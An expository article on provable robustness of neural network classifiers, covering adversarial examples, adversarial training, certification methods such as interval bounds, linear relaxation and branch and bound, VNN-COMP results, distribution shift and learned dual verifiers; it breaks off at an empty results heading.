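# Provable robustness of neural networks to adversarial perturbations and distribution shift

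## What a robustness guarantee claims

Research on provable robustness seeks mathematical guarantees that a neural network will keep its answer, or its accuracy, when someone alters its inputs or when the data in use differ from the training data. Most of this work concerns classifiers. An image classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, gives every possible class a score, and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The prediction is correct when the margin is positive, and the larger the margin, the more the scores have to change before the prediction does.

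Very small changes to an input can change a neural network's answer. Biggio's group and Szegedy's group found this independently in 2013 (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*). Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial example" for an input that a person can't tell from a legitimate one but that the network gets wrong. Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the problem. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), a network correctly read 99.2% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test set, but a simple one-step attack cut this to 6.4%.

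### Making "small" precise

A robustness proof must specify the perturbation set, which is the set of altered versions of an input over which the claim must hold. This set usually contains everything within some distance ε, called the radius, of the original input. Most papers use one of two distances. Under the maximum norm (ℓ∞), the distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel value, so each value can change by up to ε independently of the rest. Under the Euclidean norm (ℓ2), the distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

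The same number allows different amounts of change as a maximum-norm radius and as a Euclidean radius. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers per image. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a common maximum-norm radius is 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Moving all 3,072 numbers by that amount gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.74. A maximum-norm radius of 0.5 is too large to be sensible, because an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey and no classifier could tell them apart. A perturbation set can also be something other than a ball around the input. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (2021), a case study on road signs, uses limits on pixel changes alongside colour transformations that represent changes in lighting.

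Write $f_j(x)$ for the score of class $j$. A network is robust at an input $x$ with true class $y$ when its margin stays positive over the whole perturbation set:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|\le \varepsilon}\Big[f_y(x')-\max_{j\neq y} f_j(x')\Big] > 0$$

Nearly all of the difficulty in the field comes from that minimum. The scores are an irregular function of thousands of variables, with many local minima, and finding one of them does not rule out a lower one.

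### Attacks, and training against them

An attack is such a search, and most attacks use the gradient of the loss (the measure of error that training minimizes) with respect to the input, which gives the direction to change each pixel so that the error grows. The one-step attack on the digit network, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel's value by the full ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, returns the image to the perturbation set if it has left it.

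Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. For each batch of training images, the procedure runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. In symbols, with θ for the weights, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss, it aims at

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

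Mądry and colleagues applied this to CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8 brightness steps. The resulting network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, against 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. It scored 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. These attacks targeted the same network at the same radius and differed only in how much effort went into the search.

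If PGD found the inner maximum, a low training loss would be a guarantee on the training images. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that it comes close, because 100,000 random starting points around a single image led to very similar final losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. This is decent evidence but not a proof. As Silva and Najafirad (2020) explain in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, an attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a guarantee needs an upper bound.

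### Why surviving known attacks proves nothing

When an attack fails, either the perturbation set contains no adversarial example or the search missed it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed that the second explanation was often the right one. They examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, leaving out two others that came with proofs. Seven of the nine worked by making gradients useless to an attacker, mostly without removing the adversarial examples.

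A typical case is a defence that cleans up the image before classifying it, using an operation that has no usable gradient. Since the cleaned image is close to the original, the attacker can run the real cleaning step when computing the network's output, but treat it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. With this method and two others, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Of the six, four fell to 0% accuracy and the other two to 5% and 9%, while the partly broken defence fell to 55%. These figures exclude any adversarial training that the inventors had added to their defences. Adversarial training in Mądry's form was one of the two defences that did not rely on the effect, and it kept 47% accuracy.

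Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) reached similar conclusions at about the same time in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. One defence's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell from 75% under the original evaluation style to 0% under a stronger attack. They also explained why such errors are worse than ordinary measurement error. An average over a random test sample may be too high or too low, but an attack can only miss adversarial examples, so its error always overstates the network's robustness.

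Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers quickly refute most papers proposing defences. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Tramèr and colleagues then examined thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020 and broke every one. Adversarial training has held up better against attacks, though it still reduces accuracy on unaltered images. It also faces the asymmetry that Athalye and colleagues describe, in which a defender must rule out every attack but an attacker needs only one success to refute a claim of robustness.

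### Certificates, soundness and completeness

A certificate rules out every adversarial example in the perturbation set by proving a lower bound on the margin instead of searching for an attack. Suppose the smallest margin in the set is 0.8, but nobody knows this. An attack that reduces the margin to 1.1 shows only that the minimum is at most 1.1, so the minimum could still be negative. A proof that the minimum is at least 0.3 establishes robustness, even though 0.3 is far from the true value and the proof doesn't identify the worst image. A looser calculation might prove only that the minimum is at least −0.2. That bound is correct but useless, because the minimum could still be either positive or negative.

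A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a perturbation set and tries to determine whether the claim is true. It is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if, given enough time, it decides every claim, either with a proof or with a counterexample. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a sound verifier as one that misses no violations and a complete verifier as one that raises no false alarms. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "not certified" is sound. But for networks built from the common ReLU unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero, complete verification is NP-complete, so its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Most verifiers that people run on larger networks are therefore sound but incomplete. Some methods also relax soundness slightly. Li, Xie and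 Li (2020), in *SoK*, call verification probabilistic when it may certify a non-robust input with some small probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1%.

### Four accuracies and their order

Four measures of accuracy apply to a given network, test set and perturbation set. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly without perturbation. True robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. This is the measure of most interest, but nobody can compute it for most networks. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the attacks that someone has tried. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved that the network's answer is correct under every allowed perturbation.

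Their order follows from the definitions:

$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{true robust} \;\le\; \text{empirical robust} \;\le\; \text{clean}$$

Certified accuracy is at most true robust accuracy, because a sound verifier certifies only inputs that are robust (with probabilistic certificates, this holds up to the stated failure rate). True robust accuracy is at most accuracy under attack, because a robust input withstands every attack within the perturbation set, including the ones that were tried. Accuracy under attack is at most clean accuracy, because the unaltered input belongs to its own perturbation set, so an input the network already gets wrong also counts as a failure under attack. These inequalities need not hold if the figures use different norms or radii, so both should be checked when comparing numbers from different papers. At radius zero, clean and true robust accuracy are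 equal, and as the radius grows, true robust accuracy can only fall or stay level.

Suppose a network correctly classifies 90 of 100 test inputs. An attack finds adversarial examples for 30 of those 90, and a verifier certifies 45 of the remaining 60 as robust. The other 15 are undecided, so the true robust accuracy is between 45% and 60%. A stronger attack that finds adversarial examples for five of the 15 would lower the upper bound to 55%, and a tighter proof technique that certifies eight of them would raise the lower bound to 53%. Running attacks for longer never raises the lower bound. A complete verifier with unlimited time would decide all 15 cases and give the exact robust accuracy.

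Which inputs remain undecided depends on the network as well as the verifier. Brau and colleagues stress that being robust and being certifiable are separate properties, and neither implies the other. A network trained with aggressive data augmentation may be hard to fool yet have no structure that a proof can use. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, but its margins may be so thin that the certificates are nearly worthless.

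The names of these measures vary, sometimes confusingly. Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, report "verified" accuracy where others write "certified", which is harmless. But *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses "empirical robust accuracy" for the share of inputs that its verifiers certify. This share is the lower bound, while the term usually refers to the upper bound.

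Certified accuracy is also measured on one trained network and one sample of inputs. With 100 test inputs, a certified accuracy of 45% has a standard error of about five percentage points as an estimate for new inputs from the same source. The choice of network can matter far more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares digit classifiers whose training differed only in the random seed. In one set, clean accuracy had a mean of 99.468% and a standard deviation of 0.057%, while certified robustness had a mean of 54.3% and a standard deviation of 28.9%. A two-point lead on a single training run is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

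Computing certified accuracy requires true labels, which are available for a test set but not for a deployed system's inputs. A certificate alone shows that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class for every input. Its prediction can be certified at every input, but its certified accuracy on a balanced ten-class test set would be 10%.

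### One input, or a whole distribution

The guarantees discussed so far are pointwise. Each certificate covers one input and its perturbation set, and certified accuracy counts how many test inputs have one. Suppose a company trains a road-sign classifier on photographs from a sunny region and then sells it in a snowy one. This is realistic, since the five road-sign datasets in *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking* (2024) all come from sunny weather. A certificate for a photograph of a stop sign might cover every version in which no pixel value changes by more than 8 steps. Snow stuck to the sign turns red pixels white, which changes some values by well over 100. Even 100% certified accuracy on the sunny test set would give no assurance about the snowy photographs.

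A distributional guarantee has a different form. It bounds average loss or accuracy over every distribution in a stated set, usually all those within some distance of the training distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big] \le c \quad \text{for every distribution } Q \text{ in the set}$$

In general, neither kind of guarantee implies the other. A network can be guaranteed at least 85% accuracy under every distribution in the set and still misclassify one particular sign every time it appears, provided that the sign is rare enough. But if every snowy photograph were a sunny one with the same label and no pixel changed by more than ε, accuracy in the snowy region would be at least the true robust accuracy in the sunny one, though real snow changes pixels by much more than that.

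How the distribution changes also matters. Let $p$ be the distribution in the sunny region, $q$ the distribution in the snowy one, $x$ an image and $y$ the sign it shows. Under covariate shift, the mix of images changes but the relation from image to label does not, so $q(x)\neq p(x)$ while $q(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)$. Snowflakes and white backgrounds are examples of covariate shift, as long as the sign remains legible. Under label shift, the frequencies of the classes change but each class looks the same as before, so $q(y)\neq p(y)$ while $q(x\mid y)=p(x\mid y)$. An example is a region with more ice warnings and fewer beach signs.

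Covariate shift and label shift are easy to confuse, but they call for different corrections. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) illustrate label shift with a cough, which is weak evidence of pneumonia in normal times and much stronger evidence during an epidemic, although the disease causes the same symptoms. Likewise, a blurred triangular sign is more likely to be an ice warning where ice warnings are common. So under label shift the most likely label for an ambiguous image changes, which covariate shift rules out by definition. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) adds concept shift, where the images stay the same but their correct labels change, as when a neighbouring country gives a familiar sign another meaning. Moving a classifier to a new region will probably involve all three shifts. Lipton and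 colleagues note that correcting for a shift is impossible without assumptions about how the distribution changes.

It is unclear how much snow impairs traffic sign detection in practice. In *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection*, Temel, Alshawi and colleagues (2019) tested detectors in snow, haze, rain and other difficult conditions. Under severe conditions, precision (the share of detections that are correct) fell by 0.17 on average and recall (the share of signs found) by 0.28, but these figures pool all the conditions. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which draws on data from more than 60 countries, reports that its own system missed fewer signs in heavy snow (0.27%) than in clear weather (0.52%). Its explanation is that cars drive more slowly in bad weather, so the camera captures more frames of each sign. If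 that is right, the shift that mattered was partly in drivers' behaviour, which a set of distributions built only from snowier versions of single photographs would have left out.

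## Proving that one network is robust at one input

To certify one input, many verifiers reverse the sign of the margin and bound the largest violation of a property, which holds if even that violation is negative. Dvijotham and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem over the values in every layer of the network:

$$\text{maximise}\;\; c^\top x_K + d \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_0\in S,\quad x_{k+1}=h_k(x_k)\;\;\text{for } k=0,\dots,K-1$$

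Here $x_0$ is the input, $S$ the perturbation set, $h_k$ the function that layer $k$ applies, and $x_K$ the vector of class scores. The vector $c$ and the number $d$ encode the property. To check that class $i$ never outscores the true class $y$, we set $c$ to +1 at position $i$, −1 at position $y$ and 0 elsewhere, with $d=0$, which makes the objective the score of $i$ minus the score of $y$. A ten-class network needs nine such checks per image. Other choices of $c$ and $d$ express other properties, such as never predicting a particular unsafe label.

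A very small network is enough to show how the main methods work. It has one input $x$, which may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and two hidden units, one receiving $x$ and the other $-x$. Its margin is

$$m(x) = 1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

At any $x$, one unit outputs $|x|$ and the other outputs zero, so the margin is $1.5-|x|$. Its minimum is 0.5, at both ends of the range, so the network is robust. This is easy to see by hand, but a verifier needs a method that also works with thousands of units.

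### Why exact answers can be expensive

Most of the layer equations are easy to handle because they come from affine layers, which multiply their inputs by weights and add constants. Linear programming solves problems with millions of such equations. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, each of which either passes its input through unchanged or outputs zero. The whole network would be linear if each ReLU's behavior were fixed, but $n$ ReLUs allow up to $2^n$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$ for 300 ReLUs.

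Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete by turning a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each naming three conditions of the form "this variable is true" or "this variable is false", and the puzzle is to find values for the variables that satisfy at least one condition in every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause with conditions $q_1,q_2,q_3$:

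$$y = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$$

This equals 1 if any condition holds and 0 if none does. The network then adds up the results for all $n$ clauses, and the sum can reach $n$ only if the formula has a solution. Since a network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, the proof uses a few more ReLUs to force each input close to 0 or 1. A program that quickly decided every question about ReLU networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

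Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it once, but nobody knows an equally short check that works for every claim that no counterexample exists.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and particular instances can be much easier. The 2026 edition of a yearly contest between verifiers included 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four of the thirteen tools solved all of them (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

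Exact verification was very slow at first. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks with 300 ReLUs each, made for a prototype system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Checking one safety property took an average of about 2.7 hours per network on 41 of the networks and timed out on the other four. Larger perturbation sets took much longer to verify. At one input, proving robustness took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025, 1,331 seconds for 0.05 and 14,560 seconds for 0.1. A larger set lets more units switch between passing their input through and outputting zero, so there are more combinations to rule out.

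### Interval bounds

The cheapest useful method gives up on the exact minimum and tracks only the range of each unit. It starts from the range of each input value, which is the original value plus or minus ε, and computes ranges for one layer after another. If the inputs to an affine layer $Wx+b$ lie between $l$ and $u$, its outputs lie between

$$l' = W^+l + W^-u + b \qquad\text{and}\qquad u' = W^+u + W^-l + b$$

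where $W^+$ keeps the positive weights and replaces the rest with zero, and $W^-$ does the same for the negative weights. The lower bound pairs negative weights with $u$ because a large input with a negative weight makes the output small. For a ReLU layer the formulas are simpler still, since a ReLU never decreases as its input grows:

$$l'=\max(l,0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad u'=\max(u,0)$$

The whole computation costs only a small multiple of an ordinary run of the network.

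In the example, both hidden units receive inputs between −1 and 1, so both outputs lie between 0 and 1. The margin is then at least $1.5-1-1=-0.5$, which doesn't prove robustness because it is negative. The margin could only be that low if both units output 1 at once, which would require $x$ to be both 1 and −1. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent, although both depend on the same $x$. This looseness grows from layer to layer in deeper networks, so interval bounds are usually too loose to prove robustness unless the network was trained with them in mind.

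### Linear relaxation

A tighter method keeps some of the connection between units by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. Suppose a unit's input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive. Its output $a$ then satisfies three inequalities:

$$a\ge 0,\qquad a\ge z,\qquad a\le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

On a graph of $a$ against $z$, the ReLU is a line with a bend at zero, and the third inequality bounds it above by the straight line joining its two ends. Together the inequalities enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the bent line. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced this approximation as part of a complete verifier called Planet. Units whose input can't change sign don't need it, since they are already linear.

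Replacing every ReLU equation with these inequalities gives a linear program. The real network's activations still satisfy the inequalities, so the smallest margin in the relaxed problem is never above the true one, and a positive value proves that the network is robust at this input. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) derives the same triangle from an exact description in which each ReLU has a variable that must be either 0 or 1, by letting that variable take any value in between.

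For the example, $l=-1$ and $u=1$ for both units, and the upper lines are

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\le \frac{1+x}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\le \frac{1-x}{2}$$

When we add these, $x$ cancels and the sum is 1, so the margin is at least $1.5-1=0.5$, which is the true minimum. Intervals failed because they allowed both units to reach 1 together, whereas here a higher limit on one unit means a lower limit on the other.

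Solving linear programs is slow for large networks, especially since the method needs values of $l$ and $u$ for every unit, and good values take further programs to compute. CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) avoid this by replacing the two lower sides of the triangle with a single line $a\ge\alpha z$, for some slope α between 0 and 1. With one line above each ReLU and one below, simple substitution is enough. The verifier writes the margin in terms of the last hidden layer, replaces each unit with its lower line where its coefficient is positive and its upper line where it is negative, and works backwards to the input. The result is a linear lower bound $w^\top x+b$ on the margin. Over a maximum-norm ball of radius ε around an image $x_{\text{nom}}$, the minimum of that bound is

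$$w^\top x_{\text{nom}}+b-\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

In the example, both coefficients are negative, so the verifier uses the two upper lines and again gets 0.5.

The relaxation isn't always this good. Change the example so that both hidden units receive $x$ and have opposite weights in the output, which makes the margin $0.4-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The true margin is 0.4 everywhere. But the verifier has to use the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second, which gives

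$$m \;\ge\; 0.4-\frac{1+x}{2}+\alpha x \;=\; -0.1+(\alpha-0.5)\,x$$

With a slope of 0 or 1, the minimum of this bound is −0.6, no better than intervals. With a slope of 0.5, it is −0.1. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for good slopes, as α-CROWN does by gradient ascent. The dual variables that learned verifiers output can be chosen with similar freedom. The full triangle also gives −0.1, and no choice of slopes can do better from the same values of $l$ and $u$, because a region bounded below by a single line always contains the triangle. The proof therefore fails even though the network's margin never changes.

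### Branch and bound

A verifier can split the problem into cases by picking a unit whose input could be positive or negative and bounding the margin separately for each sign. The unit is exactly linear within each case, so it no longer needs a relaxation.

If we split the original example at $x=0$, even interval bounds are enough to prove robustness. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the first unit outputs between 0 and 1 and the second outputs 0, so the margin is at least 0.5. By symmetry, the other half has the same bound, so the margin is at least 0.5 on the whole perturbation set. The same split also lets us verify the modified network. For positive $x$ both units output $x$ and cancel, and for negative $x$ both output 0, so the bound is 0.4 in each case.

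On a larger network, the verifier discards every case whose bound is positive and splits the remaining ones again on other units. If it fixes the sign of every unit in some case, the network is linear there, and a linear program either proves the claim for that case or finds a counterexample. This makes branch and bound complete for ReLU networks. It can still take exponential time, but discarding a case early avoids checking all the cases it would have split into, so the choice of which unit to split affects the running time. According to *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), Planet had no rule for deciding which units to split first.

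A split also restricts the inputs, and a verifier that ignores this restriction loses much of the benefit. Suppose it treats the first unit in the original example as linear but still lets $x$ run from −1 to 1. The interval bound then stays at −0.5, because the second unit can still reach 1. β-CROWN uses a multiplier β to include the restriction in the bound. When $x\ge 0$, the second unit's input $-x$ is at most $-x+\beta x$ for any $\beta\ge0$. With β = 1 this upper bound is zero for every $x$, so the second unit must output zero. As with the slopes, any non-negative β gives a valid bound, and gradient steps can improve the choice. The method suits graphics processors because they can bound large numbers of cases at once.

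Other additions reduce the number of cases. Cutting planes are linear inequalities that the real network always satisfies but some points in the relaxation don't, so adding them tightens the relaxation. NeuralSAT, one of the contest's tools, uses a technique from logic solvers to record combinations of signs that it has ruled out, so that it doesn't search them again.

The amount of computation verification takes depends mainly on how many units have a sign that isn't settled in advance, and this number can differ between two networks that compute the same function. Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, makes hard test problems by rewriting a network so that more units can take either sign but the output for every input stays the same. The new network is therefore as robust as the original but harder to verify.

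### What verifiers can do in 2026

α,β-CROWN combines all of these techniques except clause learning: fast linear bounds, tuned slopes, branch and bound, multipliers for the splits, and cutting planes. It won the top-score award at VNN-COMP (2021) and took first place again in 2026. The field has grown in the meantime. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track, and a year later there were 11 teams and 24 benchmarks.

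Each problem in the contest consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and tools earn the same points for a correct proof as for a valid counterexample. In 2026 α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 93.8%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That share is slightly inflated by 1,080 problems that use tiny sentence classifiers with 128 hidden units, and without them it is 90.9%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 problems solved. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak made it in two months using an AI coding assistant.

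Konstantin Kaulen entered a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which runs a PGD attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, close to the winner's total, but only 544 proofs. This suggests that branching and related techniques account for most of the winner's proofs, though SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, and some benchmarks leave out problems that CROWN alone can solve.

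The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on a selection of benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Time limit per problem | Proofs | Counter­examples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
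| Traffic signs, networks with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verification of ACAS Xu has improved greatly since Reluplex in 2017. Three tools solved each of the 186 problems within 116 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved many of them in about two seconds, although it ran on far more powerful hardware than Reluplex did.

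A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about two thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all the VGG-16 problems. In some of those problems, only one pixel can change, while in every transformer problem all 3,072 input values can vary by up to 1/255. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU.

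These shares aren't certified accuracies either. The transformer benchmark excludes images for which a strong attack succeeded and those that a simple CROWN-like method could verify. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks also leave out the easy proofs. The results therefore measure how verifiers do on hard cases, and a random test image would often be easier.

A surprising result from a tool called ACT needs caution. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. The organisers gave ACT full marks there, but elsewhere in the main track they penalised it ten times for incorrect results or missing counterexamples. Nearly all the known counterexamples had been removed from the transformer benchmark, so an unsound verifier could score 100% on it without anyone noticing. Another benchmark tests for unsoundness by hiding counterexamples that ordinary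 attacks tend to miss, and even α,β-CROWN received one penalty there.

### What a timeout means

When a verifier times out, it has neither found a counterexample nor proved a positive bound for every case. The input stays undecided and does not count toward certified accuracy, though with more time the verifier could prove robustness or find a counterexample.

Timeouts can affect comparisons between networks. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Kaulen trained six image classifiers using a method meant to make them easy to certify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, one network had a certified accuracy of 66.0%, with 6.6% of images timing out. A wider version had a certified accuracy of 60.3%, with 14.3% timing out. True robust accuracy could be anywhere from 66.0% to 72.6%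 for the first network and from 60.3% to 74.6% for the second, so the wider network may be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

Timeouts were much rarer at the larger radius of 8/255, at 1.3% for both versions, so the certified figures there are close to the true ones. Training for the larger radius probably produced networks that are easier to verify. Both networks also had much lower clean accuracy, about 57% compared with 84–85% at the smaller radius. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 images timed out. Running those images one after another, at 1,000 seconds each, would take nearly 35 days.

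## Learned verifiers

A verifier can spend minutes on one image when the network is already trained and the test set is small, but this is far too slow during training. Dvijotham and colleagues trained a digit classifier for 90 passes over MNIST's 60,000 training images. This required computing bounds 5.4 million times, and old proofs could not be reused because the weights kept changing. They therefore trained a second network, the verifier network, alongside the classifier to predict the numbers that a proof depends on. An exact calculation then turns the prediction into a bound. The method, predictor-verifier training, relies on duality, a part of optimisation theory in which a bad prediction makes a bound looser but never false.

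### Multipliers on the layer equations

The verification problem maximises the violation $c^\top x_K+d$ subject to the layer equations $x_{k+1}=h_k(x_k)$. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, drop these equations and instead add each one to the objective, weighted by a vector of multipliers $\lambda_k$:

$$\zeta(\lambda)=\max_{x_0\in S,\;\; l_k\le x_k\le u_k}\Big[c^\top x_K+d+\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\lambda_k^\top\big(x_{k+1}-h_k(x_k)\big)\Big]$$

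Interval arithmetic gives the bounds $l_k$ and $u_k$. The values in each layer can vary freely between these bounds, even if no input would produce those values.

For every $\lambda$, $\zeta(\lambda)$ is an upper bound on the true violation. When the real network runs on the worst input in the perturbation set, the resulting values satisfy every layer equation, so every term in the sum is zero and the bracket equals the true violation. These values are among the candidates in the maximisation, so the maximum can't be lower. If $\zeta(\lambda)$ is negative for even one choice of multipliers, the property holds, and those multipliers are a certificate.

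The maximum is also easy to compute, because the values of different layers no longer appear together in any term. The problem splits into one small problem per layer, and in a ReLU layer into one per unit. For a single ReLU, the function to maximise has two straight pieces, so we only need to check the ends of the range and zero.

In the two-unit example, the violation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)-1.5$. Call the units' inputs $z_1$ and $z_2$, so that the layer equations are $z_1=x$ and $z_2=-x$, and attach the same multiplier μ to both:

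$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)-1.5+\mu(x-z_1)+\mu(-x-z_2)$$

The two terms in $x$ cancel. What remains is the same problem twice: maximise $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mu z$ for $z$ between −1 and 1. The value is $1-\mu$ at $z=1$, μ at $z=-1$ and 0 at $z=0$, and the larger of μ and $1-\mu$ is always at least 0.5. Therefore

$$\text{violation}\;\le\;2\max(\mu,\,1-\mu)-1.5$$

With μ = 0 the bound is 0.5, which matches the interval bound and does not prove robustness. With μ = 0.4 the bound is −0.3, which does prove it, and with μ = 0.5 it is −0.5, the exact answer. Any guess strictly between 0.25 and 0.75 proves robustness. A guess far outside that range, such as μ = 3, gives 4.5, which is a valid bound but too loose to prove robustness.

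For some robust networks, no choice of multipliers proves robustness. In the modified example, where the two units cancel, the best choice is 0.5 on one unit and −0.5 on the other. This gives an upper bound of 0.1, although the true violation is −0.4 everywhere, so even a verifier network that always outputs the best multipliers would fail on this example. The triangle relaxation gave the same bound, and *A Dual Approach* proves that for ReLU networks the best multipliers always give exactly the triangle bound.

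### Training the two networks together

The multipliers can be any real numbers, so a network can output them directly. Dvijotham and colleagues think a network couldn't produce multipliers for proofs that require them to satisfy constraints or solve a problem exactly, because its outputs are approximate. That claim is a little too strong, since a network's last layer can easily force each output into a range such as 0 to 1. But approximate outputs are a real obstacle when a proof needs an exact optimum.

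The classifier, or predictor $P$, has weights $w$. The verifier network $V$ has weights $\theta$, takes the predictor's activations $\mathbf{x}$ and the correct label $y$, and outputs the multipliers. The two networks share one objective:

$$\min_{w,\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[(1-\kappa)\,\ell\big(P(x;w),y\big)+\kappa\log\big(1+\zeta(V(\mathbf{x},y;\theta);x,w)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss, and κ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the bound gets. (As printed, the logarithm is undefined once ζ falls to −1 or below, so the code presumably handles that case in some other way.) Each training step goes as follows:

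1. Draw a batch of labelled images and run the predictor on them.
2. Pass the activations and labels to the verifier network to get multipliers.
3. Compute the ranges, the bound ζ and the loss.
4. Update θ by a gradient step, which tightens the bound.
5. Update $w$ by a gradient step, which makes the predictor more accurate and easier to verify.

The verifier's update and the network's weight update both lower the same loss, whereas in adversarial training the attack raises the loss and the weight update lowers it. The perturbation radius starts at zero and reaches its full value halfway through training.

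For MNIST, Dvijotham and colleagues set κ to 1, which removes the classification loss. The predictor still learned to classify because every image belongs to its own perturbation set, so a bound on the worst case also applies to the original image.

Two of the three designs tested for the verifier network were the constant verifier and the direct verifier. The constant verifier always outputs zero, so it needs no training and gives plain interval bounds, as μ = 0 does in the example. The direct verifier uses a small separate network for each layer to compute that layer's multipliers from the layer's input activations and the label.

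The backward-forward verifier also shares information between layers. Each term of the bound involves the multipliers of at most two neighbouring layers, so the best multipliers for one layer depend on those chosen for the next. Dynamic programming could in principle find the best multipliers exactly, working back from the output and then forward again, but it would need to store functions that have no usable formula. The verifier uses small trained networks in place of these functions, one set for the backward pass and one for the forward pass.

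### Results on three image datasets

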